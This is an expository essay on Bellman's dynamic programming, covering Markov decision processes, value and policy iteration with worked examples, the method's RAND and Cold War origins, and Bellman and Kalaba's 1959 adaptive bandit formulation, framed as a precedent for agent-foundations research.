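# Bellman's dynamic programming, its late adoption by reinforcement learning, and the case for idealized theories of agents

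## What are a Markov decision process and the Bellman equation?

Dynamic programming is a mathematical method for making a series of decisions when each decision affects the situation in which the next is made. The American mathematician Richard Bellman developed it in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. More than thirty years later, researchers working on machines that learn from reward realized that their methods approximated his central equation, and many learning systems now use it. This delay suggests an argument about AI safety. Since a theory of ideal decisions became useful for learning machines decades after it was developed, today's theories of ideal agents, including some that no computer could run, might also become useful later.

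The machines in that story do reinforcement learning, which means they learn how to act from the rewards that follow their actions, without being told the correct action. Alignment is the problem of building AI systems that pursue the goals their designers intended (following Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022, *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*). Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical theory of agents as groundwork for aligning AI. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, compares the theory he hopes for to Newton's mechanics. He mentions AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter defined and no computer can run, as one example of what a formal account of agency could look like, but he finds it insufficient for his purposes.

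In *Agent foundations* (2025), Altair also argues from a precedent much like Bellman's, pointing out that people designed general-purpose programming languages before they built general-purpose computers. A commenter replied that such cases are subject to a selection effect, because nobody retells the history of elegant theories that found no use. That objection applies to any single success story, including Bellman's.

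### States, actions and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of sequential choice in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. For example, suppose a factory owner has one machine. In good condition, it earns 10 in a day and is worn by the evening. Once it is worn, the owner can either run it for a day, earning 2 and leaving it worn, or spend the day repairing it, earning nothing but starting the next day with a machine in good condition.

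The state is whatever the decision maker needs to know about the present situation, here "good" or "worn". The actions are the options available in that state. A transition probability, $p(s' \mid s,a)$, is the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the factory these probabilities are all 0 or 1, but a more realistic machine would break down at random. The reward, $r(s,a)$, is the amount the owner collects for the step, or the average amount if chance affects it.

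The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an income of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and an income of 1 a day forever is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. Without discounting or something similar, the total over an endless future could be infinite under every plan, and the owner could not rank the plans.

A policy is a rule that specifies what to do in each state. The factory owner has a choice only when the machine is worn, so there are only two simple policies: always repair, or never repair. (A policy can also choose at random, with fixed probabilities.) The value function of a policy is the total discounted reward that the owner can expect from each state by following that policy. Value can differ sharply from immediate reward, since a day of repair earns nothing but may still be the most valuable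 choice.

"Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present state. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat this as a restriction on the state, not on the world, so the modeller has to include in the state any part of the history that affects the future. Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, described a fuller version of the factory example. His machine could fail from $k$ different causes, so his state was a list of $k$ numbers, each counting the items produced since someone last checked for that cause.

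### From the principle of optimality to the Bellman equation

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, a lecture he gave in 1953, Bellman proposed planning with a rule that gives the right action for whatever state turns up. He preferred this to listing every possible sequence of decisions, adding up what each one earns, and choosing the best. Two choices at each of fifty stages already make about $10^{15}$ sequences. Chance makes the listing harder still, because the best decision at stage 20 then depends on how the first 19 turned out. He argued that the list also contains far more information than anyone needs, since nobody at the first stage has to know what to do at stage 50.

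The principle of optimality makes it possible to find such a rule. Whatever the first state and first decision are, the remaining decisions must be an optimal policy for the state that the first decision produced. Bertsekas (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control*, explains this with a car journey. If the fastest route from Los Angeles to Boston passes through Chicago, then the part from Chicago to Boston is also the fastest route between those two cities. Otherwise the driver could take a faster route from Chicago and reach Boston sooner.

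The principle of optimality can fail when the state leaves out information that affects the best choice. Suppose the law limits drivers to ten hours at the wheel per day. The best route onward from Chicago then depends on how long the driver has already driven that day, so "in Chicago" is no longer an adequate state. F. G. Foster, reviewing Bellman's 1957 book for *Economica*, complained that Bellman had not clearly stated the property a process needs for the principle to apply, and wished for examples of processes that lack it. MacTutor's *Richard Bellman's Books* reprints the passage. The modern theory fills that gap with the Markov property and a total that is the sum of discounted rewards.

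The step from principle to equation is short. Split the value of a state into the next reward and everything that comes after it. For a fixed policy $\pi$ this gives

$$v_\pi(s) = r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, v_\pi(s').$$

The Bellman equation sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the states that might come next. Each state has one linear equation and one unknown, so ordinary algebra solves them. For the owner who never repairs, the value of a worn machine satisfies $v = 2 + 0.9v$, which gives $v = 20$. A good machine is then worth $10 + 0.9 \times 20 = 28$.

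For the optimal policy, the best available action takes the place of the policy's own choice:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_*(s') \Big].$$

In the factory this comes to two lines:

$$v_*(\text{good}) = 10 + 0.9\,v_*(\text{worn})$$

$$v_*(\text{worn}) = \max\{\,2 + 0.9\,v_*(\text{worn}),\; 0.9\,v_*(\text{good})\,\}$$

Suppose that repair is the better choice. Then $v_*(\text{worn}) = 0.9\,v_*(\text{good})$, and substituting this into the first line gives $v_*(\text{good}) = 10/0.19 \approx 52.6$ and $v_*(\text{worn}) \approx 47.4$. Repair is indeed better, because running the worn machine for one more day and behaving optimally afterwards is worth only $2 + 0.9 \times 47.4 \approx 44.6$. For a more impatient owner, with a discount factor below 0.25, it would be better to run the worn machine for ever.

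Comparing 44.6 with 47.4 requires looking only one day ahead, but it is enough to choose the best action for the whole future because the optimal values already include everything that follows. Sutton and Barto stress that this is most of the equation's practical appeal. Each figure is the value of an action in a state, which Q-learning, a method from 1989, estimates from experience.

### Value iteration and policy iteration

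The maximum in the optimal equation spoils the linear algebra. With two states one can guess the winning action and check the guess. With thousands of states one needs a procedure, and value iteration is the simplest:

1. Start with any guess at the values, for instance zero everywhere.
2. In each state, work out the bracket in the optimal equation for every action, using the current guess for the states that follow. Keep the largest result as the state's new value. Doing this once for all states is a sweep.
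3. Repeat until a sweep hardly changes anything. Then choose, in each state, the action with the largest bracket.

The table shows the factory's first five sweeps, starting from values of zero. The last column gives the larger of the two states' distances from their optimal values.

| Sweep | Good machine | Worn, run | Worn, repair | Choice when worn | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – | – | 52.6 |
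| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0 | run | 45.4 |
| 2 | 11.8 | 3.8 | 9 | repair | 40.8 |
| 3 | 18.1 | 10.1 | 10.6 | repair | 36.7 |
| 4 | 19.6 | 11.6 | 16.3 | repair | 33.1 |
| 5 | 24.7 | 16.7 | 17.6 | repair | 29.8 |

The choice for the worn machine changes from running to repair at the second sweep and never changes back. When the guess starts at zero, the values after $k$ sweeps are the most that the owner can earn with $k$ days left. Running is correct with one day left, because a repair on the last day is pointless. With two days left, it is worth giving up the small income from a worn machine to have a good one the next day. The policy is right after two sweeps, though the values are still far from final. A decision maker who only wants to know what to do can often stop long before the values converge.

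They do settle, because each sweep brings any two different guesses closer together. Let $u$ and $v$ be two guesses, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them in any state. When we apply one sweep to each, the immediate reward for any given state and action is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when we subtract. This leaves $\gamma$ times an average of differences between $u$ and $v$. That average is at most $D$, so the two results for each action differ by at most $\gamma D$. Taking the best action on each side cannot widen the gap, since if two lists of numbers differ by at most $\gamma D$ entry by entry, so do their maxima. After the sweep, the guesses are therefore at most $\gamma D$ apart in any state.

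Now let one of the two guesses be $v_*$ itself. A sweep leaves it unchanged, because it solves the equation. Hence

$$\max_s |v_{k+1}(s) - v_*(s)| \le \gamma \, \max_s |v_k(s) - v_*(s)|,$$

and each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. The table shows this: the first sweep shrinks the error a little more than the guarantee requires, from 52.6 to 45.4, and from the second sweep onwards every entry in the last column is 0.9 times the one above it, up to rounding. The same argument rules out a second solution, since two solutions a distance $D$ apart would have to satisfy $D \le 0.9D$.

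Mathematicians call an operation that shrinks gaps in this way a contraction. Bellman had already observed in his lecture that practical problems usually meet the conditions for geometric convergence, and Sutton and Barto cite a 1967 paper by Eric Denardo for the treatment in terms of contraction mappings. The guarantee weakens as the decision maker becomes more patient. Halving the error takes about seven sweeps at a discount factor of 0.9 and about sixty-nine at 0.99. Without discounting, the argument fails. In his 1957 paper, Bellman dealt with that harder case, where totals grow without limit, and proved that the best total over $N$ stages grows like $N$ times a fixed average. To prove this, he had to assume that every state had some minimum chance of following every other.

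Policy iteration works on the rule itself and computes values only to judge it:

1. Pick any policy.
2. Evaluate it, by solving its linear Bellman equations.
3. Improve it: in each state, switch to whichever action looks best one step ahead according to those values.
4. Go back to the evaluation, and stop when no switch brings a gain.

If the owner starts with a policy of never repairing, the values are 28 and 20. Repairing a worn machine once and then following the old policy is worth $0.9 \times 28 = 25.2$, which is more than 20, so the owner switches to repairing worn machines. The new policy's values are 52.6 and 47.4. No further change improves them, so policy iteration stops after two evaluations. Value iteration needs sixty sweeps to bring the error in this example below 0.1. Comparing these counts slightly overstates policy iteration's advantage, because each evaluation requires solving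 a system of equations, which takes a long time when there are many states.

The improvement step never makes the policy worse. If departing from the old policy once, and then returning to it, gives a better result, then departing every time the same state comes up cannot do worse. Each round therefore yields a better policy or shows that the current one satisfies the Bellman optimality equation. A finite MDP has finitely many policies that pick one action per state, so the rounds must end. Sutton and Barto credit policy iteration to Bellman's 1957 book and Ronald Howard's 1960 book. They also show that value iteration is policy iteration with each evaluation stopped after a single sweep.

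### The need for a model and the curse of dimensionality

Every calculation so far used the transition probabilities and the rewards. The owner knew, for example, that a good machine wears out in exactly one day and that a repair always works. Someone who has just bought the machine doesn't know these things and can't use either procedure, because both need the probabilities and rewards from the first step.

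Even when the rules of a problem are known, dynamic programming can be hard to apply. In Sutton and Barto's blackjack example, a player holds 14 and takes no more cards. Dynamic programming requires the player's chance of winning for each card the dealer might be showing, and similar figures for every other situation, before the first sweep can begin. Calculating these is laborious and easy to get wrong, whereas dealing a few thousand sample hands is easy. Bertsekas calls this obstacle the curse of modeling. He uses it to distinguish planning, which is solving a dynamic programming problem with a known mathematical model, from learning, which in its main sense is solving one without an explicit model.

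The other obstacle is size. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality. If each machine in a plant is either good or worn, a plant with ten machines has 1,024 states and a plant with forty has about a trillion, and each state needs its own entry in the table of values. Bellman and Dreyfus (1959), in *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming*, worked out what this meant for the computers of their day. If each variable can take 100 values, two variables need 10,000 entries, three need a million, which was already more than the fast memory could hold, and five need ten billion.

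Bellman had introduced dynamic programming to deal with excessive dimensionality, but it solved only part of the problem. It avoids the exponential growth in work that comes from listing every sequence of decisions as the number of stages increases, but its work still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Sutton and Barto fairly point out that large state spaces are a difficulty of the problems themselves, and that other exact methods handle them less well. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $k^n$ policies, while the work in dynamic programming grows only as a polynomial in $n$ and $k$. In 2018 they wrote that the method was practical for problems with millions of states. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and updating each one once would take about three million years at a million updates a second.

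To save memory, Bellman and Dreyfus proposed storing the value function as the coefficients of a polynomial instead of as a table. For five variables, 3,003 coefficients could replace ten billion table entries. They described this as trading "additional computing time, which is expensive, for additional memory capacity, which does not exist". The method helps only where a polynomial closely approximates the true values, and the one numerical test in their paper had a single variable, for which an ordinary table would have worked just as well.

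## Was dynamic programming idealized theory or applied operations research?

Bellman was a number theorist when he began working on sequential decisions. In 1949 he was a tenured associate professor at Stanford, spending his second summer as a consultant at RAND. He asked a colleague there, Ed Paxson, what RAND was interested in, and Paxson suggested multistage decision processes. Bellman tells this story in his 1984 autobiography, which his former co-author Dreyfus (2002) excerpts at length in *Richard Bellman on the Birth of Dynamic Programming*.

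Bellman soon had to choose between Stanford and RAND. Stanford offered another thirty-eight years of tenure and the chance to do analytic number theory. That field had attracted him since he was sixteen, but he had come to doubt that he could do what he wanted in it. RAND offered what he called the problems of contemporary society, which meant operations research, the use of mathematics to plan the work of armed forces and firms. Dreyfus recalls that mathematicians of the time treated operations researchers as second-class citizens. Bellman chose RAND. *Cold War, Dynamic Programming, and the Science of Economizing* (Klein, 2007), a history based partly on RAND's archives, dates the decision to the summer of 1952. Golomb, in the memorial tribute *Richard E. Bellman 1920-1984*, dates both his move to RAND and his invention of dynamic programming to 1953. That date is certainly too late for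 the invention, because Bellman published "On the Theory of Dynamic Programming" in August 1952.

### Gold mines and bombers

The equation that interested Bellman came from "multi-strike analysis", the planning of repeated bombing raids. In public he presented it as a puzzle about gold. An owner has one delicate machine and two mines, Anaconda with an amount $x$ of gold and Bonanza with $y$. If the machine is used in Anaconda, then with probability $p$ it extracts a fraction $r$ of the gold there and survives. Otherwise it extracts nothing and breaks for good. For Bonanza the probability is $q$ and the fraction is $s$. After each success the owner chooses a mine again. The owner wants the choices that yield the most gold, on average, before the machine breaks.

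The state is the pair of amounts left in the ground, and the Bellman equation is

$$f(x,y) = \max\{\,p\,[\,rx + f((1-r)x,\,y)\,],\;\; q\,[\,sy + f(x,\,(1-s)y)\,]\,\}.$$

It has no discount factor, but the survival probabilities do a similar job, since the owner collects later gold only if the machine is still working. The solution is a simple rule. Send the machine to Anaconda whenever

$$\frac{prx}{1-p} > \frac{qsy}{1-q},$$

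and to Bonanza when the inequality runs the other way. Each side divides the gold expected from the next trip by the chance of losing the machine on it. (The printed lecture has $1-r$ and $1-s$ in the denominators, which must be a slip.)

The rule comes from comparing the two orders of a pair of consecutive trips. Mining Anaconda and then Bonanza yields $prx + pqsy$ on average, and the reverse order yields $qsy + pqrx$. Both orders leave the same gold in the ground and the same chance of a working machine, so the owner only needs to compare these two sums. The first is larger exactly when the inequality holds.

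Suppose each mine holds 100 units of gold. A trip to Anaconda succeeds nine times in ten and extracts a fifth of the mine's gold, while a trip to Bonanza succeeds six times in ten and extracts half. The first trip would yield 30 units on average at Bonanza and 18 at Anaconda. But the ratio is 180 for Anaconda and 75 for Bonanza, so the machine should start in Anaconda and stay there until four successes have lowered that mine's ratio to about 74. Over two trips, going to Anaconda and then Bonanza yields 45 units on average, compared with 40.8 for the greedy order, which starts with Bonanza.

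Bellman recalled being intrigued that it was easiest to find the action to take first, and that the function $f$ then followed from it. He had not seen this before.

Klein explains that the machine in the puzzle stood for an expensive aircraft carrying an atomic bomb, the mines for two targets, and the gold for the damage done to them. In the summer of 1951, Edward Quade was directing a RAND project that compared types of bomber and plans for repeated strikes, and Bellman was working on the mathematics. The probabilities were hard to estimate because aircraft had dropped only two atomic bombs in war. RAND put great effort into estimating them, and by 1950 Paxson and his colleagues had calculated expected outcomes for more than 400,000 bomber configurations. Dynamic programming assumes a known model, and in this case the Air Force had paid for one.

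Even this practical problem was partly artificial. Quade later recalled that planners had to economize on bombs because the Atomic Energy Commission considered them scarce, even though the bombers in the study would take six to eight years to enter service and the country could build all the bombs it needed in that time.

### The story about the name

Bellman's best-known anecdote makes him look like a pure mathematician hiding his work from his sponsor. He wrote that in the autumn of 1950 he needed a name that would conceal the mathematics he was doing at RAND from Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense. Wilson hated the word "research" so much that he turned red when he heard it. Bellman chose "programming" to mean planning and added "dynamic", partly because he thought nobody could use that word as an insult.

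The dates in the anecdote do not fit, because Wilson became Secretary of Defense only in 1953 and the name "dynamic programming" was in print by August 1952. Autumn 1950 is also doubtful, because Klein quotes a 1951 RAND memorandum in which Bellman describes the method without naming it. She reprints the anecdote without remarking on the mismatch.

Part of the story may still be true. Klein reports that Americans associated government planning with fascism and communism, and that RAND's consultants sometimes used euphemisms for their work. But "programming" was already the military's ordinary word for planning. The Pentagon had hired George Dantzig, the inventor of linear programming, in 1946 to mechanize its planning. An Air Force officer who read "dynamic programming" would have taken it to mean planning over time, which is an accurate description. The story is therefore poor evidence that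 Bellman was hiding pure mathematics from his client.

### Precursors with clients of their own

Before Bellman, others had solved decision problems by working back from their later stages. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis for inspecting munitions, in which an inspector decides after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or test another. At RAND in the summer of 1948, Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick wrote recursive equations for Wald's problem, in which the value of a decision depends on the value of the best decisions after it. Bellman worked with Blackwell on games the following summer.

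Arrow returned in 1950 for a project on military stores that the US Office of Naval Research funded. With Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak, he studied the services' existing rule of reordering when stock falls to a level $s$ to bring it back up to a level $S$. They set up equations for the best values of $s$ and $S$ under uncertain demand. According to Klein's *Rules of Action for War and Recursive Optimization* (2007), they suggested numerical methods but gave no solution.

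The earliest case she describes is that of Pierre Massé, a French engineer who ran hydroelectric works in the Pyrenees. In 1940 he had to decide how much water to release each month while coal, the alternative source of power, was extremely scarce. His rule was to release more water as long as each additional unit was worth more now than it was expected to be worth if stored. He found that expected worth by working backwards from the future, using graphs to handle the reservoir's limits. He published his work in 1944, but Arrow's group had still not seen it in 1950.

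Bellman cited the American papers, and he acknowledged in 1952 that his equations were closely related to Wald's. He added a single principle and a family of equations that covered problems others had treated one at a time. In that sense, dynamic programming was a theory abstracted from existing applications.

### The 1953 lecture and the first computations

Bellman presented the theory to the American Mathematical Society in September 1953, in a lecture printed the following year. He opened with practical problems that fitted the theory, including planning production lines, scheduling patients at a clinic, replacing factory machinery, training workers, and buying stock for department stores and the military. He gave no results for any of them, and called them problems of the future as well as of the present.

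The mathematics soon moved away from these examples. For instance, Bellman proposed an infinite process, which he called fictitious, in order to replace a sequence of functions with a single one. He conceded that most of his equations were too hard to solve exactly and that one had to approximate.

For this he recommended what he called approximation in policy space. Suppose someone must divide a quantity $x$ between two uses at every stage, and each use earns a return and consumes part of what goes into it. Bellman started from a guess at the policy, such as always putting everything into the second use, whereas most mathematicians would start from a guess at the value function. He then worked out what that policy earns and improved the result by repeated sweeps. Since the starting values belong to a real policy, every sweep leaves them the same or raises them. Experience also helps more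 with guessing a policy, since a manager who cannot estimate a value function may well know a sensible rule. Klein adds that the Air Force wanted a policy anyway.

A month before the lecture, Bellman had worked through this division problem numerically in *Computational Problems in the Theory of Dynamic Programming* (1953). He admitted that equations from applications tend towards "resolute and impartial insolubility", and wrote that a theory that claims to be applicable "stands or falls upon its ability to produce numbers". In his example, each of the two uses has an S-shaped return curve, and the first consumes 20 per cent of what is put into it and the second 10 per cent. In the graphs, the total return rises smoothly with the starting quantity, while the best division jumps abruptly. Bellman suspected that a smoother rule would earn almost as much, but did not check.

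Bellman's autobiography contains almost the same remark, that theories stand or fall upon numbers. He says there that he took up computation after much fruitless analysis, and diffidently, because mathematicians of his generation had learned to scorn it. The 1953 paper shows that he already held this view about numbers in the theory's first years, when he had only one small example to show for it.

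By January 1956, Bellman was reporting that dynamic programming had already been applied. His three-page notice *Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1956) lists applications to industrial production, scheduling, logistics, control and "a variety of military problems". It also lists the calculus of variations, so an "application" could mean using one piece of mathematics on another. Bellman named no user and reported no savings.

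The 1957 paper that introduced the term "Markovian decision process" similarly mixes theory and application. It arose from an equipment replacement problem that Dreyfus had written about in a RAND note the month before, but nearly all of it is the proof about long-run totals. Bellman introduces the failing machine only near the end, assumes that its owner knows the chance of every kind of breakdown, and does no computation.

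In *On the Computational Solution of Dynamic-Programming Processes — XV*, Dreyfus (1958) studied when to replace two identical parts of one machine, a problem from the tyre industry. M. W. Sasieni had already published a replacement policy, but Dreyfus showed that it was not optimal and calculated policies that were. This was a definite success on a real industrial problem, though a small one.

Ronald Howard, then a doctoral student at MIT, came to the subject partly through consulting. Stanford MS&E's *Engineering good decisions*, a memoir of him by former students and colleagues, describes his work with the chemist George Kimball on projects for the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. In 2002 Howard recalled one problem from that period, which was how the retailer Sears, Roebuck should mail its catalogues. This is naturally an MDP in which the state is a customer's purchase history, the action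 is whether to send a catalogue, and the reward is the profit on any order minus the cost of printing and postage.

Howard's policy iteration, which he devised for his 1958 thesis, recomputes the full value of the policy after every improvement, whereas the method in Bellman's lecture computed it only once, at the start. Bellman later called Howard's method the most important of its kind. The Stanford memoir gives no figure for what any client gained from it. If Sears did profit, other firms were slow to follow. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (2006) describes current practice as "invariably myopic", because firms mail to the customers most likely to order from the present catalogue and ignore the effect on later orders. Its authors were proposing a replacement, so they had a reason to put this strongly, but their description suggests that the catalogue problem had not become a routine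 use of MDPs in almost fifty years.

### How well each description fits

The case for calling dynamic programming idealized theory rests on its assumptions and on mathematics that went beyond what any user needed. Bellman later wrote that the control theory of his day assumed that one knows causes and effects, the objective, how long the process will last, and what to observe, and can measure it exactly. He wrote that none of these assumptions holds uniformly in the real world. He also worked with Sherman Lehman on a problem no client needed solved, a continuous version of the gold-mining problem in which fractions of the machine work in both mines at once. Klein points out that nobody can send fractions of a bomber to two targets, but the exercise led Bellman to connect his theory with the calculus of variations.

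The description of dynamic programming as applied operations research is right about where the problems came from, who paid for the work, and what counted as a solution. Klein argues that military needs shaped the theory itself, because the client wanted rules of action that scarce computers could produce. Her later working paper, *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* (Klein, 2015), extends the point to Cold War research on rational allocation, which had to fit what machines could calculate. Analysts also didn't have to wait for a breakthrough to try dynamic programming. In the 1950s they could already use it to solve small problems with known probabilities, as Dreyfus did.

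On balance, dynamic programming was applied work that produced a very general theory, although there is less evidence of early practical benefits than one would expect from the lists of applications. Its applied origins weaken the simplest version of the precedent for agent foundations, in which an abstract theory goes unused for thirty years until engineers find a use for it. Dynamic programming had sponsors and computed examples within about four years of Paxson's suggestion. The long delay was in applying it to machines that learn from reward.

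Still, Bellman's close contact with applications did not make it obvious to him that dynamic programming could be applied to control. In the early 1950s he was also working on control problems, such as how to return a disturbed system to equilibrium as fast as possible with a limited force. He and his colleagues used the calculus of variations, which looks for the whole best path at once. They filled hundreds of pages and found that a small change in a problem could completely change its solution.

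Bellman had meant dynamic programming for decisions under chance, and had not thought of using it on deterministic control problems. Eventually he realized that an engineer who controls a machine also wants a policy that takes account of the time remaining. Engineers already called such rules feedback. Bellman later used the pursuit of a rabbit to illustrate the difference between feedback and a course planned in advance. One pursuer calculates his entire path before starting, while the other keeps looking at the rabbit and heads for where it is now. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent if the rabbit runs straight at a known speed, but the second pursuer has a better chance of catching it if it swerves.

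Bellman said he should have seen the connection several years earlier. He added that hindsight makes such steps look logical, and that nobody should take tidy histories too seriously.

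## Did Bellman have learning machines in view?

Bellman was writing about machines that learn by 1959. The common statement that he developed his theory without learning in view is roughly true only of his first few years on the subject. It is easy to get that impression from histories of reinforcement learning, which usually say that the field took learning by trial and error from animal psychology and, separately, value functions and the Bellman equation from optimal control. A 2024 review, *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Applications in Healthcare and Robotics*, gives this account.

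### Learning in the early work

In the summer of 1951, while he was working on the gold-mining equation, Bellman also worked with Harold Shapiro and Theodore Harris on an equation from the theory of learning. In the autobiography that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman says that they wrote a long paper on it but never published it. The work circulated inside RAND in 1952, under a title that placed it among "decision processes". Karlin, a colleague, published his own results on the same equation in *Some Random Walks Arising in Learning Models. I* (1953) and explained where the equation came from.

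Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller had proposed a model of an animal that chooses again and again between two alternatives, say left and right. Let $x$ be its present chance of going left. In the case that Bellman's group analysed, each choice strengthens itself. Going left raises the chance to $\alpha + (1-\alpha)x$, and going right lowers it to $\sigma x$, where $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ are fixed numbers between 0 and 1. In the long run the animal settles on one side, and the chance $\varphi(x)$ that it settles on the left satisfies

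$$\varphi(x) = x\,\varphi(\alpha + (1-\alpha)x) + (1-x)\,\varphi(\sigma x).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.8$, the solution is $\varphi(x) = x$, so an animal that starts by going left 30 per cent of the time has a 30 per cent chance of ending up always going left.

This closely resembles the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, since it sets a quantity's value now equal to its average value at the next step. But it has no reward and no maximum. The model describes how a habit forms, and nobody in it is trying to choose well. Karlin credits Bellman with the proof that the equation has only one continuous solution. The 1951 work therefore shows that Bellman knew the mathematical psychology of his day, but it doesn't show that he saw dynamic programming as a way to learn.

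Bellman's 1953 lecture comes closer. He ended the printed version by referring readers to four papers on "the general theory of learning processes". Judging by their titles and Karlin's account, three of them concern models like the one above. The other, by Selmer Johnson and Karlin, is about how best to sample from two populations, where, unlike in that model, someone has to make choices.

Statisticians had encountered that kind of problem in practical work. Herbert Robbins's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952), which Bellman also cited, describes how P. C. Mahalanobis estimated the acreage under jute in Bengal in 1938 by running small surveys first and using their results to design the large one. Mahalanobis later recommended revising any experiment as the data accumulate, but that recommendation doesn't specify the best way to revise it.

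Bellman's own paper on sequential experiments appeared in the Indian journal *Sankhyā* in 1956, but a note added to the printed lecture in November 1954 already lists it as a RAND paper. It treated a discounted version of what is now called the two-armed bandit problem, according to *A comparison study of optimal and suboptimal intervention policies for gene regulatory networks in the presence of uncertainty*. In a bandit problem, a gambler chooses repeatedly between two levers without knowing how often each one pays, and can find out only by pulling them. Bellman had thus applied dynamic programming to learning from reward, in the modern sense, within about five years of Paxson's suggestion, though as a problem for experimenters and not yet for machines.

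### The construction of 1959

Bellman was writing about learning machines by 1959. *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959), a RAND paper revised that February, proposed a mathematical theory of decision makers that improve with experience. Bellman and Kalaba thought such theories essential for "the understanding and development of automata and of machines that 'learn'". In November, they wrote in *On adaptive control processes* (Bellman and Kalaba, 1959) that control devices of this kind had impressive military and commercial implications, that interest was high in both the United States and the Soviet Union, and that theory and construction were both in their infancy.

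Of the many things that a decision maker may not know, the February paper takes up only one, the effects of its actions. (Kalaba did try a case of unknown purpose the same year. Kalaba (1959), in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes*, includes a controller with only partial knowledge of its objective.)

They sorted problems by how much the decision maker knows about the effects of an action. At level zero the effect is certain. At level one it is random, but the decision maker knows the probabilities, as in an ordinary MDP. At level two the probabilities are fixed but unknown, like those of a coin that may be biased. Higher levels could add uncertainty about which kinds of uncertainty are possible, but the paper stops at level two.

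At that level the physical state no longer contains everything that matters for the decision. Two gamblers in front of the same two levers should act differently if one of them has watched the left lever fail twenty times. Bellman and Kalaba therefore added the decision maker's beliefs to the state. They called this addition the information pattern, and later writers call it the information state. It requires assuming that the decision maker starts with some estimate of the unknown probabilities, treats it as correct until more evidence arrives, and has a rule for revising it after each observation. They used Bayes's theorem, which reweights each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted what happened.

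Write $s$ for the physical state and $G$ for the current estimate, so that $G(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance the decision maker now gives to reaching $s'$ after action $a$. Let $f_N(s,G)$ be the best result that it can expect with $N$ decisions left. In their basic version only the final outcome counts, and

$$f_N(s,G) = \max_a \sum_{s'} G(s' \mid s,a)\, f_{N-1}(s', G'),$$

where $G'$ is the estimate after revision in the light of $s'$. This is a Bellman equation like the others, except that $G$ does two jobs in it. It supplies the probabilities for the average, and it is also part of the state, which the next observation will change. An action can therefore be worth taking for what it does to $G$ alone.

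### From a distribution to two counts

Solving this equation as it stood would require a table with a value for every possible estimate, and an estimate here is a whole probability distribution. There are infinitely many distributions, and no obvious way to list even a representative sample. Bellman and Kalaba conceded that this effectively ruled out a computational solution.

Their way out was to assume more. Suppose that the decision maker knows the form of the randomness and is unsure of only one number, the probability $\theta$ that some event happens on each trial. Let $g(\theta)$ describe its beliefs about that number at the start. After the event has happened $m$ times and failed to happen $n$ times, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that it will happen next:

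$$p_{m,n} = \frac{\int_0^1 \theta^{m+1}(1-\theta)^n\, g(\theta)\, d\theta}{\int_0^1 \theta^{m}(1-\theta)^n\, g(\theta)\, d\theta}.$$

The order of the results has dropped out, and so has everything else about the past except $m$ and $n$. Since $g$ never changes, those two whole numbers can replace the distribution in the state. Over fifty trials they take only 1,326 different pairs of values. If the decision maker starts by treating every value of $\theta$ as equally likely, the integrals reduce to

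$$p_{m,n} = \frac{m+1}{m+n+2},$$

which is 1/2 before any trial, 2/3 after one success and 1/3 after one failure.

Bellman and Kalaba illustrated the reduction with a controller that tries to keep a quantity near zero. At each step a random push of size 1 arrives with unknown probability, and the controller adds a correction of limited size. Its state is the current value of the quantity and the two counts. The example was easy in one respect, because the controller can always work out afterwards whether the push arrived, whatever correction it made. It therefore never has to accept worse control to learn more about the probability.

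### Two pulls

A gambler with two levers does have to give something up. Suppose she has two pulls and wants as many wins as possible. She knows that the left lever pays with probability 0.5. The right lever pays with a fixed probability she does not know, and she treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For a single pull, the levers are equally good, since $p_{0,0}$ is also 0.5.

If she starts with the left lever, she expects 0.5 wins from that pull and learns nothing. She expects another 0.5 from her second pull on either lever, so she expects 1 win in total.

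If she starts with the right lever, the first pull is still worth 0.5, but now the result tells her something. Half the time she wins, and the right lever's expected chance rises to 2/3, so she pulls it again. Half the time she loses, its chance falls to 1/3, and she switches to the left lever, which still pays 0.5. Her expected number of wins is

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1.083.$$

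The extra 0.083, or one twelfth of a win, is the value of information. It comes entirely from being able to switch levers after the first pull. If she had to pull the same lever both times, the right lever would be worth exactly 1 win, the same as the left.

It follows that she should sometimes start with the lever that looks worse. With two pulls, the right lever is the better start as long as the left one pays less than 5/9 of the time, or about 0.556. With three pulls the limit rises to 13/22, about 0.591, because she has more time to profit from what she learns. The enlarged Bellman equation produces all of this without any separate rule for exploration. With $N$ pulls left it reads

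$$f_N(m,n) = \max\{\,0.5 + f_{N-1}(m,n),\;\; p_{m,n}[1 + f_{N-1}(m+1,n)] + (1-p_{m,n})f_{N-1}(m,n+1)\,\},$$

where the first option leaves the counts alone and the second changes them.

### What became of adaptive dynamic programming

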